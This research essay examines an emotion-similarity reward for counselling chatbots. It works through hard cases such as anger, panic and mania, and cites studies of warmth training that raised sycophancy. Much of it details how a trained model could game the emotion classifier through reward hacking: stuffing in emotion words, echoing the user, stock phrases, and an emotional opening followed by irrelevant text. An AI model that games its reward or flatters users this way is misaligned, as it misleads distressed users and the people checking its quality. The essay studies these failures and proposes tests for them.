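Recognizing a user's emotions may not help a model predict which reply the user wants. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven people held 200 real conversations with language models, labelled their own emotions and ranked alternative replies. Models that recognized emotions better were not generally better at predicting the preferred reply. Ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on naming exact emotions, so rankings on that measure are mostly noise. The models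 differed much more in predicting preferences, and five of them tended to rank higher the replies that users ranked lower.

### Five hard cases

**Anger at the assistant** creates a problem that no similarity formula can solve. Suppose a user writes, "You gave me the wrong resit date and I missed it!" and the classifier returns 0.8 for anger and 0.2 for neutral. An irritable reply with 0.7 anger and 0.3 neutral has a similarity of 0.90. An apology with an offer to help might register as 0.6 sadness, because of its remorse, and 0.4 neutral, and so have a similarity of 0.15.

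If the user is equally angry at the exam office, a little indignation on their behalf might be welcome, and a long apology would be odd. The user's emotion distribution is the same in both cases because it records the kind of emotion but not its object. Any reward that takes only the two distributions as input must therefore rank an indignant reply and an apologetic one in the same order both times, and that ranking must be wrong in at least one case.

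At least one existing model already seems to tone down anger when it replies. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and West measured how strongly the internal representations of a small Llama model pointed towards the user's emotion. Average alignment fell from 0.239 for the user's message to 0.125 for the reply. It fell most for fury and anger, by 0.269 and 0.229, and rose slightly for gratitude. The researchers used only 20 messages per emotion and did not test whether the replies helped. Still, the result suggests that a similarity reward would oppose the model's existing tendencies most strongly when users are angry.

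Panic calls for a steady reply, perhaps one that names the fear once and then gives short instructions. If the user's message is 0.9 fear and 0.1 neutral, and the steady reply is 0.1 fear and 0.9 neutral, their cosine similarity is only 0.22. An alarmed reply would score far higher, but it may seem to confirm that there is something to fear.

Grief is the most favourable of these cases for the reward. In *Empathetic and Emotionally Positive Conversation Systems with an Emotion-specific Query-Response Memory*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) give three possible replies to someone mourning the basketball player Kobe Bryant. "Come on, cheer up" is crass and would rightly score low on a similarity reward. "I'm extremely heartbroken these days" matches the sadness, but they argue that it may make the user feel worse. Their preferred reply expresses sorrow and then hopes that his family and fans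 can recover. The sorrow would raise its score, and the hope would lower it somewhat. The replies are illustrative, and they did not test how mourners react.

When a user is happy about something harmful, an appropriate reply contains very little joy. If a user is delighted to have posted an ex-partner's address online, the model should express concern or disapproval, because matching the delight would endorse what the user did.

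Some companion apps already seem to express little disapproval. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) had simulated users talk to Replika, a companion chatbot. Curiosity was the dominant emotion in 39.8% of its replies and caring in 20.7%, while anger, annoyance and remorse each appeared in under 1%. The researchers worry that Replika is poorly equipped to set limits because it so rarely expresses disapproval or disappointment. A reward for matching the user's emotions would make these emotions even rarer when a user is happy about something dangerous.

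Mania is harder because the elation can be a symptom. Someone in a manic episode may sleep very little, feel wonderful and have grand plans. The message may contain nothing harmful, so a check on the plan would find no problem, and an enthusiastic reply would match the user's emotion very well. A clinician would want the conversation to stay friendly but become slower and calmer. The main danger of matching the elation is its effect on what the user does and writes next.

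### What happens over several turns

DELTA's reward scores one reply at a time, but each reply can affect the user's next message. Let $f_t$ be the share of fear in the user's message at turn $t$, and suppose the reply expresses a fraction $s$ of that fear. A very simple model of the next message is

$$f_{t+1} = a f_t + b\,(s f_t) = (a + bs)\,f_t$$

where $a$ is how much of the fear persists by itself and $b$ is how strongly the user picks up fear from the reply. Suppose $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.4, and the conversation starts with a fear share of 0.5. If the reply matches the fear completely, $s$ is 1 and fear grows by 10% per turn, reaching 0.81 after five exchanges. If the reply expresses a quarter of it, fear shrinks by 20% per turn and falls to 0.16. The break-even point is $s = 0.75$. The similarity reward favours $s = 1$ at every turn, even while the user is getting worse.

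Whether mirroring helps depends on the sign of $b$. Some frightened people calm down when another person shares their fear, which would make $b$ negative and mirroring helpful. Others take the shared fear as confirmation that things are bad.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. Users' sentiment predicted the chatbot's in later turns, and vice versa, and both became more positive during conversations. As topics became more negative, the chatbot followed the user's sentiment less, while its relative influence on the user rose from 46.1% to 68.6%. This suggests that users tend to pick up the chatbot's tone, especially on negative topics. A similarity reward would make the chatbot follow the user more closely on those topics, where it had followed least. Because the study measured sentiment, it would not distinguish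 fear from grief.

Companion chatbots partly mirror their users' emotions. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that a one-unit increase in an emotion in users' messages went with an increase of 0.09 to 0.33 in the chatbot's reply, depending on the emotion. Even the largest of these increases is far from an exact match. After a sudden rise in a user's emotion, the chatbot's rose too. The paper links this to both rapport and escalation.

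The evidence closest to mania concerns false beliefs. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) ran 300 conversations between GPT-4o-mini and simulated users, and found that paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people's delusional conversations with chatbots. People influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly, while the chatbots' influence on people lasted longer. The strongest influence was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. If emotions behave similarly, one elated reply could keep a conversation elated for many turns.

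None of these chatbots was trained with a similarity reward, and a model can match someone's excitement without accepting their beliefs. But the studies show that a reply that looks reasonable by itself can still be part of a harmful loop.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) also found that long conversations can amplify delusion-related language. When the researchers gave the model a score for such language at each turn, the effect shrank or reversed. Measuring the user's state can therefore help a model steady the conversation, whereas a similarity reward trains the model to copy that state.

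DELTA's training cannot show how a reply affects the client's later emotions, because the client's lines are recorded and stay the same whatever the model says. Training with simulated users would show these effects, but a similarity reward summed over the conversation would still be highest when the model matched the user's emotion at every turn. It might even favour replies that keep users in emotions that are easy to match.

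### What attunement and warmth can cost

Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who want to change habits such as drinking, separates attunement from other things a good counsellor does. When clients argue against change, the counsellor should respect their view but keep discussing the subject. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tested whether training can teach both.

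They took 452 moments of this kind from transcripts of counselling sessions and trained models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This method uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without computing a reward. In one version, every rejected reply was confrontational. An AI judge then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 142 moments held back from training. It chose which reply kept the client's goal in view and, separately, which was better attuned:

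| Model | Wins for goal persistence | Wins for attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 40% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 38% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 45% | 81% |

A score of 50% means no change. All three trained models lost persistence, and Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing in return. When a client mentioned drinking five or six beers in an evening, Qwen3-8B replied before training that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it, but after training it replied, "That's a good point."

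Higher attunement doesn't seem to require less persistence. An instruction in the prompt raised attunement much more, with no statistically significant effect on persistence. Persistence fell further, to 26%, and attunement rose to 73% when Chen and colleagues weakened DPO's equivalent of the KL penalty. Three people with counselling training disagreed a good deal about what counts as persistence, but their majority agreed with the judge on 76% of the decided comparisons for persistence and 71% for attunement.

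Here, attunement means reflecting the client's position and respecting their autonomy. The training did not compare emotions, and a reward for emotional similarity could reduce attunement, since the closest match to an irritated client is an irritated reply. Such a reward still carries the same risk of optimizing one part of good counselling and losing another. DELTA's reward has no term for the client's goals, so it doesn't penalize replies that lose sight of them.

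Training for warmth can also make models less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five models to imitate them. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. When the researchers instead trained three of the original models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This suggests that the warm style, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the errors.

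Rewarding a reply for matching the user's emotions differs from rewarding it for warmth. When a user is sad, a warm reply expresses caring, while a matching reply expresses sadness. When a user is angry, a matching reply expresses anger, which is nearly the opposite of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues also used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so their results don't predict the effect of DELTA's reward.

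Similarity training could still plausibly make models more sycophantic too, because agreeing with sad people is an easy way to sound sad with them. Suppose the student writes, "I've failed twice, so I'm obviously too stupid for university." A reply that agrees that it feels hopeless may match the emotion better than one that gently points out that two failed exams don't show the student is too stupid. The reward has no accuracy term to offset the difference. Researchers could test for this effect by running Ibrahim and colleagues' questions on DELTA's reply model before and after GRPO, with and without a sad remark from the user.

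## How a model can exploit the emotion classifier

An irritable reply to an angry user matches the user's emotions, even if it is a bad reply. A model can also score well with text in which the classifier detects the user's emotions but a human reader doesn't. None of the examples of this second kind below comes from a similarity reward, but they come from systems that also score emotion, empathy or sentiment automatically, so they suggest what DELTA's reward might encourage.

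### Why exploitation is likely

DELTA's text classifier receives only the reply, so the reward doesn't measure whether the reply answers the client. The classifier also works best when a text names its emotions explicitly, and it was trained on short Reddit comments, which are not much like counselling replies.

The classifier's training data may also contain accidental cues. *RRM* (2024) deliberately added similar cues to a reward model's training data, putting some of the preferred answers in bold and adding an emoji to others, each with a probability of one in ten. A reward model trained this way tends to prefer answers with these decorations, even poor ones. A classifier trained on Reddit comments can likewise learn to treat "great" as a sign of admiration without anyone planting the cue.

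Training reinforces replies that the model has already generated, so a model can learn to exploit a weakness only if it first produces a reply that does so by chance. If one reply in twenty opens with "I'm so scared for you", about 19% of DELTA's groups of four replies will contain at least one with this opening. If the chance of a bare list of emotion words is one in a million, only about one group in 250,000 will contain such a list. A capable model will therefore probably pick up fluent habits first, and these are also the hardest to notice.

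Four forms of exploitation seem likely:

| Form | Example reply to the student who failed the exam | Seen after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Added emotion words | "The resit dates come out in March. Scared, sad, afraid, crying." | Yes, with rewards for empathy and for recognizing emotions |
| The user's wording repeated | "You failed the exam again and you're scared to tell your parents." | Not reported, even with a reward for shared words |
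| Stock phrases | "I'm so sorry. You're not alone. It will get better." | Yes, with rewards based mostly on users' reactions |
| Emotional opening, irrelevant text | "I'm so sad and scared for you. The library closes at six." | Something similar, in weak chatbots from 2019 |

### Adding emotion words

The most direct observation comes from an older therapy chatbot. Law, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique*, built a Mandarin guide to a self-help method in which people imagine caring for themselves as children. They used PPO to train a small language model to rewrite the chatbot's stock sentences more empathetically. The reward was a weighted sum:

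$$r = w_e r_e + w_s r_s + w_f r_f \qquad\text{with}\qquad r_f = \frac{1}{\text{PPL}} - \text{RP}$$

The empathy score $r_e$ is a classifier's logit for "highly empathetic". The semantic score $r_s$ is another classifier's logit for the meaning of the original sentence. In the fluency score $r_f$, PPL is perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and RP is a penalty that grows with each repeated word, excluding common words such as "the". When Law and colleagues removed RP, the model began to repeat keywords and empathetic terms, which raised the semantic and empathy scores.

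A model can raise its score by repeating empathetic words, because a logit has no upper limit and can keep rising even when the classifier is already almost certain. The perplexity term does little to prevent this, since repeated text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. DELTA's similarity score cannot exceed 1, which limits the gain from repetition, but GRPO can still produce a full-size update from a small gain. DELTA's published reward formula has no repetition penalty.

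With the penalty in place, the system did well in a small trial with 42 participants. Of those who used the PPO model's replies, 96% found them fluent and natural, compared with 77% for a version trained by imitation. The share who found the chatbot highly empathetic was almost the same, at 85% and 86%. Law and colleagues had checked all the replies by hand before the trial, so it gives little evidence about what the model would have produced unsupervised.

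Emotion recognizers have shown the same weakness more recently. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model that lists the emotions of a person in a video but does not hold conversations. Its main reward compares the listed words with human labels, using emotion wheels to count synonyms as the same emotion. The model therefore loses no reward for using a synonym, and each additional emotion gives it another chance to match a label. The model began to produce long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues had also removed the KL penalty because it limited performance, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to its original style.

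Their remedy was to multiply the reward by a length penalty. Let $n$ be the number of emotion words in the answer and $k$ the number of human labels. The penalty is 1 if $n \le k$. For longer lists, they tried three formulas, and tried them again in a later paper, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026):

| Multiplier for longer lists | Value for 9 words and 3 labels | Test score in *AffectGPT-R1* | Test score in *AffectGPT-RL* |
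|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(n-k+1)$ | 0.14 | 67.44 | 67.60 |
| $k/n$ | 0.33 | 67.79 | 67.79 |
| $\log k / \log n$ | 0.50 | 68.05 | 68.05 |
| None | 1 | 68.39 | 68.39 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. The strictest one also made the reward deteriorate, so Lian and colleagues prefer the other two. The logarithmic penalty, which they describe as the mildest, is not the mildest when there is only one human label. Since $\log 1 = 0$, it gives no reward for a two-word answer, whereas the other formulas still give half.

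The model with the unreadable answers has the highest test score, because the test uses the same kind of emotion-wheel measure as the reward. The gap is small, and repeated runs in *AffectGPT-RL* suggest that the differences between the penalties are mostly noise. Still, anyone choosing a model by this score alone would have kept the one that exploits it. DELTA's EAS has the same limitation when it is both the training reward and the measure of success.

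A similarity reward would instead encourage the model to list synonyms for the user's own emotion, such as "scared, afraid, terrified". Naming every emotion would lower the reward, because the probabilities must sum to one and each irrelevant emotion takes some away from the relevant ones. But when the model can't tell what the user feels, naming every emotion is a fairly safe choice. In the earlier example, a reply divided evenly among four emotions had a similarity of 0.52 to the student's words, compared with 0.21 for pure comfort.

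### Repeating the user's words

Copying the user's message is the surest way to match its emotion distribution. The same classifier scores both texts, so a word-for-word copy has a similarity of exactly 1. This holds even if the classifier mislabels a sarcastic "Great. My parents will love this" as joy, because it will label the copy as joy too. Copying helps less in DELTA because the client's voice and face also affect the score. A copy of the student's words would have an EAS of about 0.66.

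A model is unlikely to start by copying whole messages, but it will often restate part of one: "You failed the exam again, and you're scared to tell your parents." Counsellors do this to show that they have understood. One such reply isn't evidence of exploitation, but it is suspicious if the model restates the message every time and adds nothing.

In a 2020 study, Jaques and colleagues trained a bot solely on a reward for sharing words with the user. Users gave it an average quality rating of 2.58 on a seven-point scale, the second-highest of eight bots trained on single rewards, although the margins of error were about 0.5 either way. But it had the lowest score for positive reactions from users, such as laughter and cheerful replies. The researchers did not report any parroting, but they used a KL penalty, which would have discouraged it.

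Matching is easier still when the model writes both texts. One reward in *AffectGPT-R1* was given when the emotion words in the model's written reasoning agreed with those in its final answer. When this was the only reward used in training, the model's test score fell from 62.52 to 57.55. Lian and colleagues suggest reward hacking as a possible cause, since a model can make two texts agree without either being right. In a single DELTA reply, the model can't exploit the reward this way because the client's side of the comparison is fixed. It could if developers trained it on whole conversations, where its replies affect what the user says next.

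### Stock phrases

Jaques and colleagues measured their trained chatbots' shift towards polite, cheerful and supportive language using lists of phrases. The supportive list includes "you're not alone", "you'll be fine" and "it will get better", and the polite one includes "no worries" and "have a great day". Bots trained only to make users laugh became especially supportive and cheerful, even though their reward counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's next message.

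The sentiment classifier is probably not the main cause of the shift toward cheerful replies. The shift had already appeared in the 2019 version of the study, whose listed rewards did not score the bot's own sentiment. Jaques and colleagues suggest that cheerful replies had drawn positive responses from people in the training conversations. If so, the bots had correctly learned that users respond well to cheerfulness, though not necessarily how to hold a good conversation.

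A bot from the 2020 study is a closer parallel to classifier exploitation. Its only reward was the sentiment of its own messages, as estimated by the emoji classifier DeepMoji. Of the eight single-reward bots, it had the lowest ratings for overall quality (1.90) and for relatedness to what the user said (1.88). Yet its users reacted more positively than those of any other bot. People apparently answer a cheerful message cheerfully even when it has little to do with what they said, so users' reactions are a poor check on this kind of exploitation.

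With a similarity reward, the best stock phrase depends on the user's emotion. The classifier may label "I'm so sorry" as remorse and count it as sadness, so the phrase would earn reward when the user is sad. It would earn less with a frightened user and would reduce the reward with an angry one. A model could therefore learn one stock phrase for each emotion and still appear responsive.

DELTA may show a similar change. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the system's reply became more explicitly empathic after GRPO. They present this as an improvement, and it may well be one. The average authenticity score from the AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose from 76.05 to 78.48, which would be surprising if the replies had become hollow. But exploiting the classifier would also produce more explicit emotional language, and one example can't show whether the change was improvement or exploitation.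 Counting the most common phrases before and after training would help.

### An emotional opening followed by anything

The fourth form exploits the lack of a relevance check. Suppose a reply opens with a sentence that matches the student's emotions exactly and continues with the neutral text about resit dates. As a simplification, assume the classifier's output for the whole reply is the average of its outputs for the two halves. The reply then scores 0.375 for sadness, 0.125 for fear, 0.475 for neutral and 0.025 for caring.

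The reply with the opening and the resit dates has a similarity of 0.61 to the student's words, up from 0.26 without the opening. A reply that acknowledges the student's feelings and then offers comfort scores 0.54. When the student's frightened voice and composed face are included, the gap widens, with scores of 0.60 and 0.48, because the neutral half of the first reply matches the composed face. The first reply would score just as well with the library's hours in place of the resit dates, since the reward depends only on the emotions in the text.

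This is a borderline case of misreading, because a human reader might agree that the first sentence expresses sadness and fear. But after reading the library hours, that reader would conclude that the writer didn't mean it, and the classifier can't draw that conclusion.

The closest observed case is in the 2019 chatbot study. When a user asked one bot what was up, it replied that it was glad to see them and "so happy that you're not alone". After the user thanked it, the bot wrote, "i'm sorry, but i'm glad to see what you think." Both replies are warm but incoherent. Jaques and colleagues had trained this bot with a KL penalty, which did not prevent the problem. But these models were often incoherent anyway, and a modern model would be much more coherent to begin with.

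In *HPRO*, Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in emotional speech by training a synthesizer with rewards for both emotion and content. Without the content rewards, the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong rose from 4.02% to 13.61%. They interpret this as emotion crowding out content, but the speech's emotional similarity to the target, as measured by a separate model, also fell from 0.672 to 0.584, below the 0.637 of a version trained with no emotion rewards. The result shows that content needs its own reward, but not that the synthesizer traded clarity for emotion.

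A stricter fix is to give no reward unless the content is acceptable. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) rewards synthetic speech for its style, but sets the reward to zero if a transcript of the speech differs too much from the intended text, to prevent "expressive gibberish". A counselling system could similarly withhold the similarity reward from replies that don't address the client's message. But it has no script to compare replies with, so it would need another model to judge relevance, and the dialogue model could learn to exploit that model too.

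### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimization means training past the point where the reward is a useful guide. At first, the reward and the true quality rise together. Later, the reward keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls.

The reply about resit dates shows how this could happen. As the emotional opening takes up more of the reply, its similarity to the student's words changes as follows:

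| Share of the reply taken up by the opening | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Most people would probably prefer a reply with one sentence acknowledging their feelings to a reply with none, but few would want a reply that contains nothing else. The similarity score keeps rising as acknowledgement takes up more of the reply, so it matches readers' preferences only up to a point.

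The classic measurement of this effect is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they let a large preference model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The improvement in true quality, as judged by the large model, roughly followed

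$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$ to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The improvement is back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$, or about 2.7, times as far from the start. Larger reward models allowed higher peaks. These were preference scores on general instructions, so the formula may not fit an emotion classifier, but the rise and fall probably carries over.

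Studies of emotional rewards compare finished models and don't trace a full over-optimization curve. The clearest contrast is in the 2020 chatbot study. Before reinforcement learning, users gave the chatbot 16.03 out of 35 across five ratings, and their positive reactions were slightly below average, at −0.04 standard deviations. One of the trained versions got the best reactions of any bot in that comparison, at 0.25 standard deviations, but its total rating was only 11.30. Jaques and colleagues point to the small amount of training data and to rewards that did not capture everything people want from a conversation. They also saved each bot at three stages of training and chose the best version by chatting with it, which is a sensible precaution against over-optimization because the reward cannot show when to stop training.

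In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined a speech synthesizer trained to produce speech that an emotion classifier would label with a target emotion, such as anger. They found that it had learned to add mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t"), which the classifier counted as emotion. Twenty listeners rated its speech as more expressive than that of a synthesizer trained by imitation (3.65 against 3.52 on a five-point scale) but less natural (3.61 against 3.72). Wang and colleagues call the loss of naturalness substantial, but the margins of error overlap, so the clicks are better evidence of exploitation than the ratings are.

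The method in that study also makes exploitation easier than it would be in DELTA. It calculates exactly how each change in the speech would alter the classifier's output, then adjusts the synthesizer in the direction that raises the score most. GRPO has to find high-scoring replies by sampling, which is slower but leads towards the same weaknesses if training lasts long enough.

The researchers improved the classifier by retraining it with less extreme labels, clips that mixed two emotions, and small distortions chosen to fool it. Its accuracy on one unfamiliar set of recordings rose from 64.4% to 81.7%, though the gains on two others were only 2 to 4 percentage points. A synthesizer trained with the improved classifier scored 3.78 for expressiveness and 3.81 for naturalness, the highest scores on both measures.

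DELTA's results do not show over-optimization, since both the EAS and the judge's rating of counselling quality rose after GRPO. But Yang and colleagues report scores only from before and after training, so the trained model could be well short of peak quality or just past it. Having people or an independent judge rate several saved versions from a longer run would show which.

### How to test the classifier

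DELTA's text classifier is public, so researchers could measure how much each form of exploitation pays without training anything. They could start with about 200 client messages and replies written by counsellors, and edit each reply in four ways:

- add three synonyms for the client's strongest emotion;
- insert a sentence copied from the client's message;
- put a stock phrase such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this" at the start;
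- keep the opening sentence and replace the rest with text from a reply to another client.

They would then calculate the similarity to the client's words before and after each edit. A fifth version with a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of any change comes from length alone.

Some edits may raise the score by bringing a reply closer to the client's emotions, so a higher score alone does not prove exploitation. Several readers should see each exchange and label the emotions in the original and edited replies. The researchers could then compute the same similarity from these labels. An edit exploits the classifier if it raises the classifier's score clearly more than the readers' score. The readers should also say which reply they would rather receive.

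This test would show which weaknesses the classifier has, but not whether the model learns to exploit them during training. To find out, researchers would need to run DELTA's reply model from before and after GRPO with new clients. They could count emotion words, copied phrases and repeated openings in both sets of replies, and score both sets with DELTA's classifier and a second one trained on different data. If the EAS rose with DELTA's classifier but stayed flat with the second, the model would probably have learned the quirks of DELTA's classifier. If it rose with both, human readers would still have to check the replies, because both classifiers can give too much weight to words like "scared".

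## Bland replies and the loss of variety

A model can become bland without exploiting the classifier. It may hedge within a single reply, mixing a little sadness, fear and calm without expressing a clear emotion. Or it may give nearly everyone the same reply, even if that reply is strongly emotional.

Sameness differs from hedging because it depends on how the policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, divides probability among replies, rather than on how a single reply's emotion distribution, $p_y$, divides it among emotions. A similarity reward scores only $p_y$, so if a hundred students send the same message, a hundred copies of one reply earn the same average reward as a hundred different replies with the same emotion distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about right-or-wrong rewards, where repeating one correct answer scores as well as giving the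 full range of correct answers.

Average emotion scores can't separate hedging from variety. Suppose a model writes ten replies, five purely sad and five purely caring. Their average is half sadness and half caring, but so is the average of ten identical replies that each mix the two equally. Entropy, $H$, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads, shows the difference:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + \text{JSD}(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

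Here $\bar p$ is the average of the $n$ emotion distributions. The first term on the right measures how mixed each reply is. The second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence extended to more than two distributions, measures how much the replies' emotions differ from one another. Both sets of ten replies total 1 bit, which comes entirely from the second term for the sad and caring replies and entirely from the first for the identical mixed replies.

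### When hedging pays

DELTA compares each reply with the client's words, voice and face. Suppose the classifiers are certain that the words are sad, the voice is frightened and the face is angry. A purely sad reply has a similarity of 1 to the words and 0 to the voice and face, so its average similarity is 0.333.

Now take a reply with one third of each emotion. Its midpoint with pure sadness is $m = (\tfrac23, \tfrac16, \tfrac16)$, so

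$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac12 + \tfrac23\log_2 2\right) = 0.292 + 0.167 = 0.459$$

The square root is 0.678, which gives a similarity of 0.322. By symmetry, the similarity to the voice and face is the same. Copying therefore scores slightly higher than the mixed reply under DELTA's formula. Without the square root, the mixed reply would score 0.541, much higher than copying.

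The root favours copying because it magnifies small departures from an exact match.

Real classifiers are rarely certain, and a little uncertainty reverses the order:

| Each client distribution | Copy one, with the root | Average of all three, with the root | Copy one, no root | Average of all three, no root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on its own emotion | 0.333 | 0.322 | 0.333 | 0.541 |
| 0.98 on its own, 0.01 on each of the other two | 0.364 | 0.369 | 0.394 | 0.602 |
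| 0.8 on its own, 0.1 on each of the other two | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.702 | 0.833 |
| 0.8 on its own, 0.2 on neutral | 0.404 | 0.394 | 0.467 | 0.633 |

With the root, hedging becomes advantageous once each client distribution puts just under 0.99 on its own emotion. The average also does better, by 0.48 to 0.46, when each distribution puts 0.8 on its own emotion and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other seven in DELTA's list.

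The last row is an exception because the three distributions share only neutral. This overlap shrinks every distance by the same factor, $\sqrt{0.8}$, so the order cannot change. Hedging also loses when two of the three client distributions agree. If the words and voice are both certainly sad and the face is certainly angry, copying the sadness scores 0.667, while averaging the three distributions scores 0.483. Without the square root, averaging would score higher, at 0.720 to 0.667.

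The gain from hedging can be small. For the student who failed the exam, the best blend found earlier scored only 0.009 higher than the best copy, although GRPO can turn even that difference into a full-size update. The same arithmetic applies to words alone when the model can't predict which emotion the classifier will return.

Yang and colleagues don't report how mixed the emotions in their models' replies were, but one model's scores could be a sign of hedging. Before any reinforcement learning, Mistral 7B had the highest EAS. Its replies were about equally close in emotion to the clients' words (45.83), voices (45.84) and faces (40.84). GPT-5.2's replies were closer to the words (51.68) but much further from the voices (33.84) and faces (29.37). Hedged replies would produce even scores like Mistral's, but so might neutral replies to clients with composed voices and faces. The average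 entropy of the replies' emotion distributions would help distinguish these explanations.

### When the message looks neutral

Suppose the student writes, "I failed the exam again. I suppose I should look into a resit." The classifier might return 0.7 for neutral, 0.2 for sadness and 0.1 for fear. The reply giving the resit dates would then score 0.73 for similarity to the message, up from 0.26 when the student wrote about crying. The mirroring reply would score 0.46 and the comforting one 0.35.

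The formula treats neutral as an emotion to match, so a reply to a neutral message scores well by being neutral too. Sometimes a neutral reply is right, since this student may just want the dates. But people also describe terrible things flatly, as in "I haven't slept since the funeral". If the classifier misses the emotion and returns neutral, the reward favours a flat reply.

Leaving neutral out of the comparison also makes the score depend on traces of emotion that may be classifier noise. The reply with the resit dates has 0.05 each for sadness, fear and caring, and without neutral these rescale to one third each. It would be safer to skip the similarity reward when a message is mostly neutral and score the reply with another measure.

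### What a KL penalty preserves

The variety of replies depends on the policy, and here the KL penalty matters. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the training objective $J(\pi)$, the expected reward minus the penalty, leaves

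$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose the reference model answers the student with a mirroring reply 10% of the time, an evenly mixed one 30% and a comforting one 60%. Their similarities to the student's original message are 0.90, 0.52 and 0.21. The optimum then depends on $\beta$ as follows:

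| $\beta$ | Mirroring | Evenly mixed | Comforting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| 0.385 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.04 | 99.98% | 0.02% | almost 0% |

Weakening the penalty at first makes the replies more varied, because mirroring replies, which were rare at the start, become more common. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.385, mirroring replies outnumber comforting ones, and variety soon collapses. The last row uses the coefficient from the original GRPO. That method also divides by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the penalty further, roughly as if $\beta$ were multiplied by that standard deviation.

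GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, drew the general conclusion from this formula. At the optimum, the ratio between two replies is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

A small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With $\beta$ at 0.001, reportedly a common value, if two replies were equally likely before training, a reward gap of 0.01 makes the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The emotion classifier's errors are often larger than 0.01, so noise alone could determine which consoling phrase the trained model favors.

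*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that every reply the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is too weak for a counselling system, because the probability can still be so small that no user will ever see the reply.

### Why equally good replies can still disappear

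If two replies have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the optimum keeps their original ratio at any $\beta$. For example, if the reference model writes "I'm so sorry" twice as often as "That sounds exhausting" and the two score the same, the optimal model also writes it twice as often, though training may never reach that optimum.

Without a KL penalty, maximizing reward does nothing to preserve variety in a model's replies. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone eventually turns a language model into a "degenerate distribution". This matters for DELTA if its training followed the published objective, which has no KL penalty.

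Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how ties break during training. They consider a model that chooses among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

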